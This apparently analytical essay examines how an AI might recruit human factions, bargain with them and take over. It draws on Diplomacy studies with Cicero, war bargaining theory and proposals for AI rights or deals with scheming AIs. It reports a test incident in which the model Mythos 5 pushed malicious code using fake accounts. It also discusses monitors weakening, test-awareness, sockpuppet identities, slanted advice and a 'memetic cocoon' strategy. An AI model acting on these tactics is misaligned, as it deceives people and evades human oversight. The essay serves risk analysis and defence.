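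Wongkamjan and colleagues report the percentages in the third row, which make people look six times as likely to lie to Cicero. Both of those percentages divide by all 7,395 messages that people sent. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other, partly because it held more of the seats, so they had more chances to lie to it. The last row corrects for this, and shows that a message to Cicero was about 2.7 times as likely to be a lie. (The two counts in the first row add up to 32 more than the reported total, which is too small a difference to matter.)

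The researchers suggest that players lied to Cicero because they believed it didn't hold grudges. This belief was reasonable, since Cicero planned its messages only for the current turn. An AI whose copies shared records could remember every lie told to any of them, which would give people more reason to be honest with it.

Players also suspected Cicero more than it seems to have deserved. They took 14.4% of its messages for lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from humans, although by the researchers' rough measure Cicero broke its commitments about half as often as humans did. In the survey, 45% of respondents agreed that human players communicated transparently, but only 17% said the same of the AIs.

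Knowing that a computer was present may explain part of this distrust. Cicero was also usually winning, so its ordinary attacks may have felt like betrayals, and it changed its plans whenever a new message gave it reason to. Being asked to judge every message may have made people warier in general. Comparing the 2022 and 2024 games can't isolate the effect of disclosure because the games differed in too many other ways, including turn length and the number of Ciceros.

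Despite being more suspicious, people caught only five of the 45 lies that other people told them. They called 7.1% of the messages from other people lies, so they would have caught about three by accusing at random. An expert who reviewed messages from four games agreed with just 5 of 289 accusations. But the expert also agreed that only 3 of 75 messages marked as lies by their senders were lies, so the expert was probably looking for a narrower kind of lie, such as a broken promise about a move.

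Software might be better at spotting deception. *Should I Trust You?* uses Cicero's estimates of what moves are worth to flag proposals that are likely deceptive. But nobody has such estimates for the real world, where an AI's aims may be unknown.

An AI that approached a faction openly would probably meet more distrust than Cicero did in 2022. In the 2024 games, where players knew about Cicero, its suggestions succeeded about half as often as people's did. Such distrust helps protect humanity, but people who can't tell honest offers from dishonest ones will also refuse some honest ones, and an AI can avoid the distrust altogether by hiding that it is an AI.

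### Several identities, one AI

Each Diplomacy player controls one power, and everyone can see which one. In reality, an AI could appear to a faction as several unconnected people. It could threaten a government under one name and offer protection under another, or invent a rival bidder to make the government decide faster.

An AI model has already tried something like this on a small scale. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of hacking skills in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. It had given the model open internet access and switched off some of its safety filters, so the test doesn't show how often a released model would do this.

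Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that the model also researched the project's maintainers, whom it was trying to fool, and signed one bug report in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish speaker. One fake persona insisted that the code was safe, and another agreed. The maintainer, who knew nothing about the model, still rejected the code.

Fake supporters work because people treat agreement among strangers as evidence. Suppose a maintainer thinks new code is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and that an independent reviewer would approve 80% of safe code and 20% of harmful code. After three independent approvals, the maintainer should be 98% sure the code is safe. If the code's author controls all three reviewers' accounts, the approvals are not evidence of safety, and the maintainer should still be only 50% sure.

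A little suspicion greatly reduces the effect. If the maintainer thinks there is a 20% chance that the accounts are fakes that would approve anything, three approvals should raise the maintainer's confidence to only 75%. The same suspicion would make three honest reviewers just as unconvincing. If people came to expect fake accounts everywhere, an AI would find it harder to recruit allies with them, but human groups would also find it harder to trust one another.

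An AI recruiting allies in reality could learn a lot about each person before contacting them. Cicero knew nothing about its opponents as individuals, but this AI could read everything an official had published over twenty years, and perhaps stolen emails. Personal information did little to make AI more persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. It would be more useful for choosing whom to approach, such as a minister who is in debt or a general who expects to be dismissed.

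### The AI as adviser

An AI could work openly as a faction's adviser, without pretending to be human, and still conceal its aims. The faction would then tell the AI about its own private conversations and plans, which Diplomacy players keep from one another.

According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero couldn't see conversations between other players, so it estimated their plans by generating 1,000 possible combinations of their orders and giving more weight to those that coordinating players would be likely to choose. An AI that advised several rival governments could know their actual plans, provided that its copies could share what they learned. Each government could prevent this by running its adviser on its own computers, cut off from the internet.

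Isolating an AI adviser wouldn't prevent it from slanting its advice. It could advise a government well on a hundred small questions and mislead it on the one that mattered. The government would then be serving the AI's ends without having agreed to an alliance. To outsiders, this kind of takeover might look like an ordinary war between human factions.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) considers Diplomacy an ideal setting for studying how far people should rely on AI, partly because they can clearly observe the outcomes. A player who follows bad advice in spring may lose a province by autumn and know why. If a government follows advice on a trade agreement or a weapons programme, it may wait years for a result and still not know what would have happened otherwise. This difference favours the AI, because its bad advice is harder to recognise.

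A government can still compare advisers by putting the same question to AIs from different companies and to its own staff, then looking into any disagreement. This would be more likely to catch a single dishonest adviser than to catch several AIs that shared the same aims or had learned from similar data.

### What people can find out about an AI

Humanity's main advantage is that people can examine an AI in ways no Diplomacy player can examine an opponent. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes auditing a model before release, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Researchers could partly inspect even Cicero by reading the planned orders in its records.

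Testers can also put an AI in the same situation over and over. After the incident with the fake accounts, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the record of its actions. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that it began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. A Diplomacy player can't replay a past turn repeatedly to find out whether Austria is trustworthy.

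Another method is to change one fact and see whether the behaviour changes. UK AISI repeatedly edited the model's summary of its work so far to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, in The Indian Express, reports that this didn't reduce the rate of attacks. When the researchers asked the model whether going ahead would be harmful, it often agreed that it would. Someone who could only talk to the model, as a Diplomacy player talks to an ally, might have found that answer reassuring.

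Developers can search past conversations too. After four other incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during tests, Anthropic scanned a large collection of transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, more than any human staff could read. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. But a reviewer closely related to the models under review may overlook the same things they do.

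Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is something like seeing a player's private notes. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it works.

### Why inspection is becoming less dependable

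*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that let a monitor catch an AI doing something undesirable. The researchers, working at UK AISI, tested leading models before release and found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain why written reasoning is becoming less useful. As models improve, they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some training methods can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI considers these abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

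Written reasoning can also mislead even when it isn't blank. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies. A monitor reading this reasoning might see an honest mistake, even though the model often acknowledged the harm when asked directly. The researchers therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

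Tests have a related weakness, since an AI may behave better when it notices it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in replays of the incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether better training or awareness of being tested explained the improvement.

The difference greatly affects how much evidence a clean record provides. Suppose an AI would betray its users in 5% of a certain kind of situation. Sixty independent tests would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in those, the chance would fall to 26%, and testers would need about 600 tests to get back to 95%. If it recognised every test and behaved well, no number of tests would catch it. These figures are invented, but they show why making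 tests more realistic can help more than running more of them.

Even so, people can learn far more about today's AIs than one Diplomacy player can learn about another. UK AISI noticed the July incident because of unusual data leaving its systems, without needing to read the model's reasoning. According to its *Incident Report*, it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what had happened.

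A faction that an AI tried to recruit might have none of these advantages. Developers, and the few outsiders they let in, hold the records and run the tests. A government that received an offer from an AI on someone else's servers would see only what the AI chose to send. If the AI already controlled those servers, as in Shulman's scenario, it might also have altered the records. The government could ask the developer to investigate, but it would have to reveal the offer, and it might not want to if it hoped to get ahead of its rivals.

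## Who enforces a bargain between an AI and a human group?

In Diplomacy, only the other players can punish a traitor, and they may gain more by joining the attack. Outside the game, most people make bargains in countries where courts and police can force a seller to deliver and jail someone for helping a criminal.

Salib and Goldstein describe a simple sale that, without a court, is another prisoner's dilemma. An honest exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, but cheating an honest partner gives 5. A court can make the cheat pay damages and costs, which cuts the payoff from cheating to 2. Each side then does better by keeping its word, whatever the other does.

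Today an AI can't make an enforceable contract, and a recruit can't sue it. Even an AI with full contract rights couldn't use them to hold anyone to a criminal plot, because courts refuse to enforce agreements to commit crimes.

### How the threat of punishment deters recruits

Helping a hostile AI could also be a crime in itself, such as computer fraud or, for an official, treason. Suppose an AI offers a technician $1 million to leave some servers unguarded. The technician would give up $5 million to avoid prison and sees a 30% chance of going there. In millions of dollars, the job is worth on average

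1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5

so the technician refuses. Diplomacy has no such deterrent, because the rules allow every betrayal and the players go home unharmed. This difference favours humanity.

But the state can punish the technician only if the state survives. If the technician thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI will win before any trial, and expects it to leave its helpers alone, the chance of prison falls to 15% and the job is worth an average of $250,000. The job becomes worth taking once the AI's chance of winning passes one in three. The law therefore deters people best while nobody believes the AI can succeed, and one spectacular early success could bring the AI many recruits.

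### Where punishment fails

Criminal law mostly punishes people who know what they are doing, so it does little to deter people whom an AI hires under a false identity. An electrician who wires a warehouse for what seems to be an ordinary data company commits no crime, and if the company doesn't pay, a court will order it to. This helps the AI, because people work more readily for a customer they could sue. But Shulman saw a limit to what hired help could achieve, and told Patel that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not be enough to build a military on the scale of a nation's.

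A state that shelters an AI answers to no police force, and its leaders can make helping the AI legal. Other states could still attack it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives the example of Israel, which attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence. A government that let an AI build server farms on its land would risk such an attack, unless the AI could deter it, for instance with the engineered pathogen in Shulman's scenario.

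An AI could also look for a place where enforcement is already weak. Goldstein notes that states with weak political institutions are especially vulnerable to civil war, and suggests that other countries could promise in advance to intervene if an AI revolts in such a state. A successful takeover would remove enforcement altogether. Salib and Goldstein observe that nobody can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce promises, because once the promise was broken, the victim would have no court to sue in.

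### Why two sides can miss a bargain they both want

Without an enforcer, an AI and a faction are in much the same position as two hostile countries. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that such countries should almost always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, because war harms both sides. If a war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect to get 40% on average by fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40%.

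Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, and so disagree about what settlement would be fair. Or they may agree on a settlement but have no way to bind themselves to it, which is called a commitment problem.

Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers a truce to an open gunfight. Neither can trust the truce, even if they meet every day, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

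The problem can arise even when nobody lies and both sides want peace. A country that is growing stronger may sincerely offer generous terms today, but next year it will be able to demand more, and its rival knows that. According to Fearon, the rival may attack now because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

A concession can itself cause the change in power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use the advantage to press them for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Giving an AI a site for its servers and factories would be a similar concession. Powell (2006) argued that the commitment problems Fearon had described separately all work through the same basic mechanism.

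Goldstein expects power to shift faster between humans and AIs than between countries, because AIs improve as companies spend more on computing power and data, some of their abilities appear suddenly, and they may help to design better AIs. He also thinks an off switch would be unusually hard for humans and AIs to compromise over, because an AI that accepted one would have less power to hold people to whatever they promised in return.

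### A 40% share, worked through

Suppose a government has a 60% chance of shutting an AI down if it tries today. The AI asks for help building power stations, chip factories and robots, and promises the government 40% of everything afterwards. Once the infrastructure is finished, the government's chance of shutting the AI down will fall to 5%. Suppose also that everything is worth 100 in total, and that a fight would destroy 40 and leave the winner with 60.

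| | Today | After the government has helped |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutting the AI down | 60% | 5% |
| What the government can expect from a fight | 36 | 3 |
| What the AI can expect from a fight | 24 | 57 |

Today, both sides prefer the promised split of 40 and 60 to a fight. The AI might try to haggle the government down to 36, but below that the government would do better to fight. After the infrastructure is built, the AI can reopen the negotiation and offer a little over 3, and the government does best to accept, so the AI doesn't have to attack anyone.

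A government that foresees this should help only if it thinks the AI will keep its promise without being forced to. Let q be the chance of that. Helping is better than fighting today if

40q + 3(1 − q) > 36

which means that q must be above 89%. If the infrastructure doubled the total, q would need to be only 41%, but the share that the government could still enforce would be just 6 out of 200.

The government could also refuse to help and keep its 60% chance. It loses that option if a rival will build the infrastructure instead, because its chance of shutting the AI down then falls whatever it does. Fearon's model of a rising power fits this case. Let p₁ be the AI's chance of winning a fight this year and p₂ its chance in every later year. Let δ be how much the government values next year relative to this one, and c the cost of a fight to the government, where 1 is the value of everything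 at stake for one year. Attacking now is better than any deal the AI can credibly offer if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is 0.4 and p₂ is 0.95. If δ is 0.9, the government should attack unless the damage it would suffer in the fight exceeds 45 years' worth of everything at stake. If δ is 0.5, perhaps because the leaders expect to lose office soon, it should attack only if that damage would be less than about a third of a year's worth. Leaders who care little about the future are therefore the most likely to let the AI grow, or to help it.

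### Which guarantees outlast the change in power?

An AI could try to make its promise more believable, but most ways of doing so stop working once the infrastructure is finished. The exceptions are benefits it can't take back and controls it can't remove.

Shulman suggested benefits that people can check immediately. Knowledge, such as a cure, can survive the change in power because the AI can't easily take it back. Money, land and weapons are less safe, because an AI with a 95% chance of winning a fight could demand them back. The AI can't deliver a 40% share of the future in advance.

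Payment in instalments extends the same idea. Fearon notes that strategic territory leads to war only if the two sides can't divide it finely, so that even the smallest transfer changes the odds abruptly. The government could therefore build the infrastructure in eleven stages, each lowering its chance of shutting the AI down by 5 percentage points. Each stage would reduce what the government could expect from a fight by 3, so the AI would have to pay at least 3 each time. If it paid exactly 3, the government would have received 33 by the end and could still enforce another 3, for a total of 36, the same amount it could have expected from fighting at the start.

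Paying in stages works only if the AI can't seize the earlier payments and no single stage lowers the chance of shutdown too much. If the first working chip factory cut that chance from 40% to 10%, the AI would owe 18 for that stage alone, before the factory had produced anything to pay with. The government might also not know which stage was the dangerous one. And if the AI suddenly gained new abilities, as Goldstein worries, it could become much harder to shut down between two payments.

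The AI's reputation protects the government only while the AI needs other partners. Breaking its promise would increase the AI's share by up to 37, so it should keep the promise only if it would lose more than that when other factions found out and withdrew their help. Once its factories can supply everything it needs, losing that help would do it little harm. Shulman made a similar point about the Spaniards' allies in Mexico, whom the Spanish gradually subjugated after the conquest.

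The AI could also let the government keep some power over it. Fearon points out that a rising country may have reason to give away some of its new strength, since this can prevent an attack. An AI might put a shut-off device in every chip and give the government the keys. If that kept the chance of shutdown at 60%, the 40% share would remain credible. But the AI would have gained little independence, and once it designed and repaired its own chips, it might find a way to remove the devices. It could instead claim to have trained itself to keep promises, but people can't yet check an AI's goals reliably, and the AI might retrain itself later.

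### When the two sides misjudge their strength

Diplomacy players can count each other's units, but real opponents often disagree about who would win. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't correct the Russians because they had no reason to believe what it said about its army, and revealing its plan to win would have helped them counter it. An AI that proved its strength by revealing a flaw in a government's computers would have the same problem, because the government would fix the flaw.

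Goldstein argues that humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about their odds of winning a war against each other. Nobody can convert an AI's test score into a chance of winning, and there has never been such a war to learn from. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence differently. If a fight would destroy a fifth of what they are dividing, no split can satisfy both sides once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%. Goldstein thinks that many people may see AIs as docile servants and treat a human victory as certain. An AI that put its own chance above 25% would then want more than those people would offer.

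Enemies can sometimes limit a conflict without an enforcer by stopping at a line that both recognise, such as a river or the use of poison gas. Goldstein warns that humans and AIs may have few such lines, because an AI may have no civilians for humans to spare in return and its data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests capping the growth of AI's abilities, and perhaps giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. But a cap would itself need an enforcer, and a territory would give an AI planning a takeover the place to build that it lacked.

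### Paying an AI to change sides

People could also try to recruit AIs. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that AI companies pay AIs that secretly have other goals but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. In its hypothetical example, an AI in March 2028 quietly sabotages safety research but never tries to take over because it expects to fail. In December the company deploys a stronger AI, which eventually leads to a takeover. The company might have held the stronger AI back if the first one had revealed its hidden goals.

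The early AI has few good alternatives to bargaining with people. It will soon be obsolete, its successors may not share its goals, and an AI that doesn't exist yet can't promise it a reward. People can negotiate with it now, and they would ask it to stop sabotaging their work, show how it can deceive them and report any security flaws it knows about.

In return, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests and can sign contracts for it. The AI could spend some of the money as soon as people had verified its help. The rest would stay in escrow, perhaps for years, until people had better tools for checking stored records to see whether the AI had kept its word. The company would also train the AI on documents about the deal, so that it would know about it in other conversations.

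The AI has to worry that people will break their promise to it, since they will hold the power when the promise comes due. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that they will keep it, a promise of 5% of future resources is worth 1.5%, which is better than a 1% chance of getting everything. If the AI instead had a 50% chance of taking over and valued each extra unit of resources equally, it would refuse even a promise of everything. Redwood Research therefore focuses on early AIs, although it thinks stronger ones might also accept if they gained little from having more resources.

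The proposal has other weaknesses, many of which Redwood Research itself discusses. Developers often tell AIs things that aren't true in tests and training, so an AI may mistake a genuine offer for another test, and it may find an extremely generous offer even less believable. Negotiating is also riskier for the AI than for people, because by default the AI forgets the conversation while people remember what it revealed. An AI that was never scheming might pretend to be to get what the developer offers. Nobody can immediately verify an AI's promise not to attempt a takeover.

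Redwood Research suggests that developers could agree never to lie to an AI when its instructions contain a marker that only developers can produce. Developers could also build a record of keeping small promises now. If AIs came to believe developers' offers, recruiting people would become more dangerous for any AI that needed other AIs' help, because one of those AIs might reveal the plan to developers in return for what they offered.

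### Would legal rights make AIs safer?

Salib and Goldstein go further and propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. Since no court could enforce a promise not to seize power, they rely on many small exchanges that courts can enforce. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side and a successful surprise attack is worth a one-time 5,000 to the attacker, so 1,667 exchanges are worth more than an attack.

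This calculation gives a trade many years away the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that if the players valued later trades less, they would generally just need more of them. But if each trade counts for w times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / (1 − w), which reaches 5,000 only if w is at least 0.9994. If w reflects only the chance that trade continues, and there are a thousand trades a year, an AI would need to expect at least a 55% chance of still trading a year from now. That seems achievable for an AI with secure rights, but not for one that expects its owner to replace it in a few months.

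Even if trade is worth more than an attack, each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help here too, because granting them would signal that people intend to keep trading. Rights would also give AIs something to lose. An AI that expects its owner to delete it anyway has no reason to fear a fine, but a court could take money from an AI that owned some, or bar it from certain kinds of business.

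The most serious objection is that an AI could use its earnings to become powerful enough to ignore the courts. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen. They would forbid AIs to use their wealth to become more dangerous, and would not give them broad privacy rights or a right to copy or improve themselves. They also argue that without rights, an AI strong enough to threaten humanity would attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. But the delay could make the attack more likely to succeed. The legal limits, like the government's threat in the example, would also fail once nobody could enforce them.

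Legal rights for AIs could also make recruitment easier. An AI could openly rent land, hire staff and order equipment, and courts would make its suppliers deliver. Its landlords, staff and suppliers would not have to break the law or know what the AI was building.

### A binding peace that almost nobody accepted

Even perfect enforcement doesn't help if the two sides don't want the same deal. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 language models played 54 two-player war games. A player could win by destroying the enemy's base, and either player could propose peace. If the other accepted, the game ended at once in a draw, so neither could break the agreement. The models made 14 peace proposals and accepted one.

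The scoring explains much of this. A win was worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a defeat nothing, so a player should accept peace, which counted as a draw, only if its chance of winning is below one in three. If two players fight until one wins, at least one of them has an even chance or better, and that player should refuse peace. Fearon's argument that some settlement beats fighting depends on war leaving the two sides with less in total than peace would, but in these games a victory produced 3 points in total and a peace only 2.

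The models also accepted only 3 of 46 ceasefire offers. A ceasefire prevented ordinary attacks for three turns, and the game's rules enforced it perfectly. But either side could still use more uranium than usual to launch a bomb, and bombs decided most games.

In the one game that ended in peace, DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened GLM 5.2 with a nuclear attack and said it had the 25 units of uranium needed for a bomb, though it had only 24. GLM 5.2 had 11 and accepted the draw. DeepSeek had probably been about to win, so under the scoring rules it should have kept quiet and launched the attack.

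Ricci acknowledges that the instructions may have discouraged peace, because they named the two ways to win and mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw. No humans played, and 14 proposals are too few to show how AIs would treat a better offer. If peace had been worth 2 points to each player, both should have accepted it unless one had more than a two in three chance of winning. But two players who each believed they had a 70% chance would still have fought.

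## Would people see what is at stake and unite in time?

A faction that trusted an AI's promises would still have to consider what everyone else might do. In Diplomacy, weaker players often join forces against whoever is pulling ahead, which political scientists call balancing. They can do this because they all know they are in a contest, can count the leader's supply centres, and know that a sole winner leaves the rest with nothing. People would balance against an AI only if they noticed it was ahead and agreed it was dangerous.

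### When everyone can see the leader

Suppose one player holds 14 centres and four others hold five each. The leader needs only four more to win, but the others have 20 units between them against the leader's 14. If two of the four keep fighting each other, only ten units oppose the leader. All four can see how little time they have left, but each would prefer to take a centre from a neighbour while the rest hold off the leader, so a visible threat doesn't guarantee that they will unite.

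In the 2025 study *Democratizing Diplomacy*, language models each played France against six copies of a smaller model. After each round of talks, the players rated their relations with one another from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally). Players typically rated another player lower as its army grew, but OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the others while it built a large army.

This is weak evidence about balancing. According to its caption, the graph that the paper cites for the general pattern shows how leaders rated their rivals, not how the rivals rated them. If that is right, the graph shows leaders turning against everyone else, which they might do whether or not anyone was uniting against them. All the players were AIs, and o3 had to stay friendly with only one kind of small model. Human players might have been more suspicious of a friendly neighbour with a dozen armies.

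The same researchers tested whether a player could break up a coalition that had already formed. They set up a position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve those relations in a single phase of talks. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy achieved little. Lying improved relations with another power, at least slightly, 11% of the time, and a forged command from the game's administrator did so 31% of the time. One small model played all six other powers, and few people would obey such a command, so the coalition's resistance to honest argument is probably the more useful result.

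A coalition usually needs joint attacks and support to stop a leader, and these AI players broke promises of that kind most often. Four models playing France broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to attack together or support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay out of someone's way. These rates are only a rough guide, because another AI judged which promises counted as broken and France was not necessarily part of a coalition at the time.

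### Without a scoreboard

No one publishes a measure of how close an AI is to taking over. Its strength might consist of rented servers, money, stolen passwords and officials who rely on its advice. Most of these look like ordinary business, especially if the AI operates under human names. Factions could disagree for years about whether there was a leader to unite against.

People might also have less time to act once they agreed. A Diplomacy player who has nine of the 18 centres needed to win and gains two a year is still more than four years from winning. If an AI's power doubled every six months, it would be six months from winning when it had half the power it needed.

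An AI could make itself popular before anyone was alarmed. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a post on LessWrong, describes an AI that can influence what large numbers of people believe but can't yet seize data centres or factories without a serious risk of being shut down. Such an AI would do best to build broad human support before pursuing physical power. Its supporters would form a cocoon around it, because any attempt to shut it down would also be an attack on something that millions of voters valued.

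The post does not assume that the AI could persuade everyone of the same thing. It describes a message with three layers:

- The most devoted followers would treat the AI as something close to a god.
- More sceptical people would take the religious language as a metaphor for a partnership that was making them richer.
- The most calculating would conclude that the AI was going to win anyway and that they had better be on its side.

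People in the second and third groups would have a reason not to correct the beliefs of the people below them. For example, a politician who privately thought the religion absurd might still want its members' votes.

This plan needs several conditions to hold at once. For a long time, AI would have to be good at persuasion but unable to take over directly. One AI would have to be well ahead of the rest, since a rival with a faster route to power would probably use it first. Companies would have to tolerate manipulative behaviour because it kept customers engaged. The post rates how far present conditions favour the plan, from 0 to 10. It gives 8 for how unthinkable shutting AI down would be, but only 2 for one AI being far ahead and 2 for the protection any existing movement could offer.

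Evidence on persuasion only partly supports the plan. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can out-persuade elite debaters. But the effect fades, so an AI would need to keep talking to its supporters. A widely used chatbot already keeps talking to its users, who might not think of those conversations as part of a campaign.

### How a common threat can divide its opponents

Even people who recognise a threat may not unite against it. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) presents a mathematical model of why. The model is about a conflict between people who want to stop AI from replacing workers and the companies and supporters who want to deploy it freely, so applying the model to a hostile AI extends the paper's argument.

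In the model, a conflict is a series of battles. The defenders consist of m equal parts and their opponent of n, and the opponent's total strength is s times the defenders'. The defenders win the conflict once they are n victories ahead, and lose it once they are m behind. They fight each battle with only one part of their strength, so their chance of winning it is

p = 1 / (1 + x), where x = sm/n

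and their chance of winning the whole conflict is

q = (1 − xᵐ) / (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ)

or m/(m + n) if x is exactly 1. The table applies this formula to a single united opponent (n = 1).

| Opponent's strength relative to the defenders | Defenders united | Defenders in two parts | Defenders in six parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 83% | 90% | 77% |
| Equal | 50% | 43% | 17% |
| Double | 33% | 24% | 8% |

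Division can help slightly against a weak opponent, because the opponent then has to win more battles. But Park and Tegmark proved that unity is always best against a sufficiently strong opponent.

They then suppose that uniting costs each part an amount c, and that each part would gain B from victory, counting all the future benefits but giving less weight to later ones. A part agrees to unite only if

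(increase in the chance of winning) × B > c

If the opponent is twice as strong as the defenders, uniting six parts raises their chance of winning by 25 percentage points, so each part should agree if victory is worth more than four times what that part gives up to unite. Complacency and despair both make the parts less willing to agree. If they think the opponent has only a fifth of their strength, unity seems to add about 6 points, and victory would have to be worth more than 15 times what they give up. If they think it is a hundred times as strong, unity seems to add less than one point, and victory would have to be worth about 120 times what they give up.

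Park and Tegmark identify three other causes of disunity. Some members care too little about the future, some underestimate how much they would lose if the opponent won, and some expect to gain from its victory. An AI could encourage each of these by offering immediate rewards, appearing harmless and promising its supporters a place in the new order.

Recruitment would do more damage than the model allows for, because a recruited faction adds its strength to the AI's. Suppose that six equal factions together match an AI's strength. If one joins the AI, the AI's side becomes 1.4 times as strong as the remaining five, compared with 1.2 times if that faction had only dropped out.

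On the other hand, the model assumes that any single member can block the coalition. If six members each have a 90% chance of agreeing, and decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 53%. With twenty members, it falls to 12%. Real coalitions rarely need everyone. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a few governments that could control those companies might deprive an AI of most of its hardware whatever the rest of the world did.

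Park and Tegmark support the model with historical cases. In one, Napoleon defeated 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrian troops with 38,000 of his own by fighting the two armies separately. They chose these cases because division had led to defeat, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

### The conquest of Mexico

Shulman's claim that recruits could do much of an AI's fighting relies partly on the Spanish conquest of Mexico, which Kokotajlo (2020) had already discussed at greater length in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and gained allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Afterwards the Spanish broke their treaties and subjugated their allies too.

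Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with somewhat better technology and diplomacy can occasionally conquer a much larger society. If so, an AI would not need godlike weapons or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. He imagined a war between humans with AI advisers and humans without them, in which the advisers end up ruling the winners.

Historical research supports the proportions. Hassig's *Xicotencatl* cites reports of a 60,000-man army from Tlaxcala, an independent confederacy that the Aztecs had surrounded. The archaeologist David Carballo calls the idea that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire a "blatant falsehood" in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). The exact totals are uncertain because the people who recorded them had reasons to distort them. According to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*, Spaniards who reported on their own service deliberately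 understated the native forces.

Kokotajlo's explanation is more doubtful. He credits the conquistadors with unusual cunning, which he thinks came from experience of similar conquests. But the historian Federico Navarrete argues in *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan* (2021) that Cortés can't have understood Mexican politics better than his allies did, since he learned about it from them through his interpreter, Malintzin. He didn't really command them either. Chalco wanted freedom from the Aztecs, who had conquered it fifty years earlier, Texcoco wanted more power, and Tlaxcala wanted to win a bloody rivalry. After the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520, he wanted to attack it directly, but his allies led him into long campaigns that broke up the Aztecs' network of tribute and put friendlier rulers in charge of nearby cities.

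If Navarrete is right, the local factions used the Spaniards at least as much as the Spaniards used them, which makes the example weaker evidence that a clever outsider can manipulate people into an alliance. But it also suggests that an AI might not need to manipulate people, because factions could seek its help in their own quarrels.

Tlaxcala had a chance to destroy the expedition before joining it. In September 1519, after several battles, Cortés had about 250 Spaniards left, not all of them fit to fight, and about ten wounded horses. Hassig thinks he would inevitably have lost if the war had gone on. Tlaxcala's council made peace instead. Tlaxcala had suffered heavy losses, and it had seen that Spanish guns, crossbows and horses could break up an enemy formation, giving its own much larger army an opening to exploit. Hassig also traces the decision to a struggle between two of Tlaxcala's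 provinces. The leader of one favoured war with the Spaniards, which gave the leader of the other a reason to favour peace.

The Tlaxcalans were cautious about trusting Cortés. Hassig thinks they used a massacre at Cholollan, a nearby city allied with the Aztecs, to test whether the Spaniards would commit themselves. When Cortés returned from Tenochtitlan in defeat, they demanded more in return for renewing the alliance, including lordship over three cities. After the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards in June 1521, many of Cortés's allies went home, and nobody punished them for leaving.

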